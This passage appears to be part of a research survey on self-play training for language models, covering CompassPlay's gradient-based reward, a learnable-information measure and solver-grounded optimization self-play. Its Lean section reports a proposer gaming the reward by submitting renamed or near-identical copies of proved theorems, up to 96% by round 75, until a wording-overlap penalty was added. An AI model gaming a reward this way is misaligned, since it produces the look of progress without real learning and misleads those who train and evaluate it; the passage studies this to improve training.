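*CompassPlay* tries to measure a task's usefulness from the solver's own weights instead of asking a model to judge it. For any problem with a known solution, the gradient describes how changing each weight would affect the solver's error. *CompassPlay* computes a gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ for the proposed task and another, $g_{\text{ref}}$, for reference problems that represent the skill it wants. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

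$$\cos(g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

A positive value means that a small training step on the task should also reduce the error on the reference problems. Dividing by the gradients' lengths stops the proposer from getting a higher reward just by proposing tasks with large gradients. Suppose the solver had only two weights and the reference gradient were (3, 4). A task with the same gradient has a cosine of 1, while a task with the gradient (20, 0) has a cosine of 0.6. Without the division, the first task would score 25 and the second would score 60.

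In AZR's Python tasks, the references were 32 maths problems that the proposer never saw. Over three runs of each method, the new reward raised the programming average from 56.9 to 58.4 and the maths average from 47.7 to 50.4. The maths gain is less certain because the maths scores varied more between runs. Computing the gradients takes extra time, and with equal computing time the gains shrank to about 1.0 point in programming and 0.7 in maths.

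The Lean version used the same 3,323 targets as SGS. Its proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved, and the proof provides the reference gradient. The easiest way to match the gradient is to copy the theorem. By round 39, 77.5% of the theorems eligible for a reward were the original with its names changed, and by round 75, 96% were close copies. These copies were valid theorems, but practising on them taught the solver almost nothing new.

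*CompassPlay* fixes this by multiplying the cosine by 1 minus the overlap in wording between the two theorems. Copies then almost disappeared. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 under a reward based only on difficulty. It had reached 2,010 by round 93, using 40% less computing time. Progress had nearly stopped by then, with only 21 more targets solved in the last 57 rounds, so a large difference in computing time came with only a small lead. Each method was run only once, so the lead could be chance.

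Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, by an average of 7.9 targets between rounds 15 and 115. The combined reward did better by 13.6. So different wording doesn't seem to be enough without some measure of whether the theorem helps.

### Measuring how much there is to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play should track how much its tasks contain for the solver to learn. (This is a different Liu from the first authors of SPICE and Explorer-Zero.) Their measure considers models $P$ of limited size and computing time, and finds the model $P^*$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

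$$\underbrace{|P^*|}_{\text{structure}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]}_{\text{remaining unpredictability}}.$$

The first term, the length of the model itself, is the learnable information. Random digits, like the noise on Hughes and colleagues' television, have almost none. The same sum written out a thousand times also has almost none, because a very short model can describe it. Structure depends on the model's limits, so a task that is effectively random for a small model can have structure for a larger one.

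To estimate the first term, Liu and colleagues train a model on the tasks and add up how much its prediction error falls on each token. If the error on a token is 5 bits at first and 1 bit after training, that token contributes 4 bits. The error on a random digit stays at about 3.3 bits, so it contributes nothing.

In small experiments with AZR's three kinds of task, induction tasks contained much more learnable information than deduction or abduction tasks. The amount fluctuated sharply over repeated rounds of self-play instead of rising. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewarding difficulty isn't enough, and recommend letting the model grow and having it seek new information as it improves.

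The measure might not reject SGS's disjunctions, because a solver can learn to search a long list for its one provable claim even if that skill never helps with a target. Liu and colleagues warn that learnable information need not be useful for the task. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) uses a related measure to give some questions and answers more weight in training. Its gold answers still come from a majority vote, so an informative answer can be wrong.

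### When the story and the formal problem differ

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* has a close parallel to the translation errors among SGS's targets. It trains a model on planning problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make. The proposer writes a story, a mathematical model of it and code to solve that model. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solves the mathematical model, and the optimal value it finds becomes the gold answer. The solver sees only the story and must come within 1% of that value.

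Gurobi can establish that a mathematical model has a best solution, but it doesn't check whether the model matches the story. If the story requires at least 20 deliveries and the model allows at most 20, Gurobi gives the correct answer to a different problem. The proposer's prompt requires the model to match the story exactly, but the paper claims only that the prompt and the solver's task encourage this.

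A story can also leave out a detail that the model has to settle. In a published example from the first round, a factory makes two products from limited materials and labour, but the story leaves unclear whether the factory can make part of a unit. If it can, the best plan is 7.5 units of one product and 35 of the other, for a profit of $177.50. With whole units only, the best plan is 8 and 34, for $176. The 1% tolerance happens to accept either answer here, but with smaller quantities the gap could easily be larger.

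The solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the problems that Gurobi could solve. The system discards these, which probably removes many mismatches along with problems that are merely too hard. A mismatch can still survive if both roles sometimes make the same mistake. Comparing only the best values also misses some errors. For example, a solver that ignores a limit on labour will still pass if the factory runs out of materials first.

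Despite these gaps, training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy from 68.4% to 90.3% on 1,492 problems from outside benchmarks, so most of the practice was probably sound. Part of the gain came from the proposer's reward, which favours problems whose variables and constraints depend on one another. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, accuracy was 86.9%. These rules apply only to the mathematical model, so measuring how often the stories match it would take a separate check, such as having people compare a sample of stories with their models.
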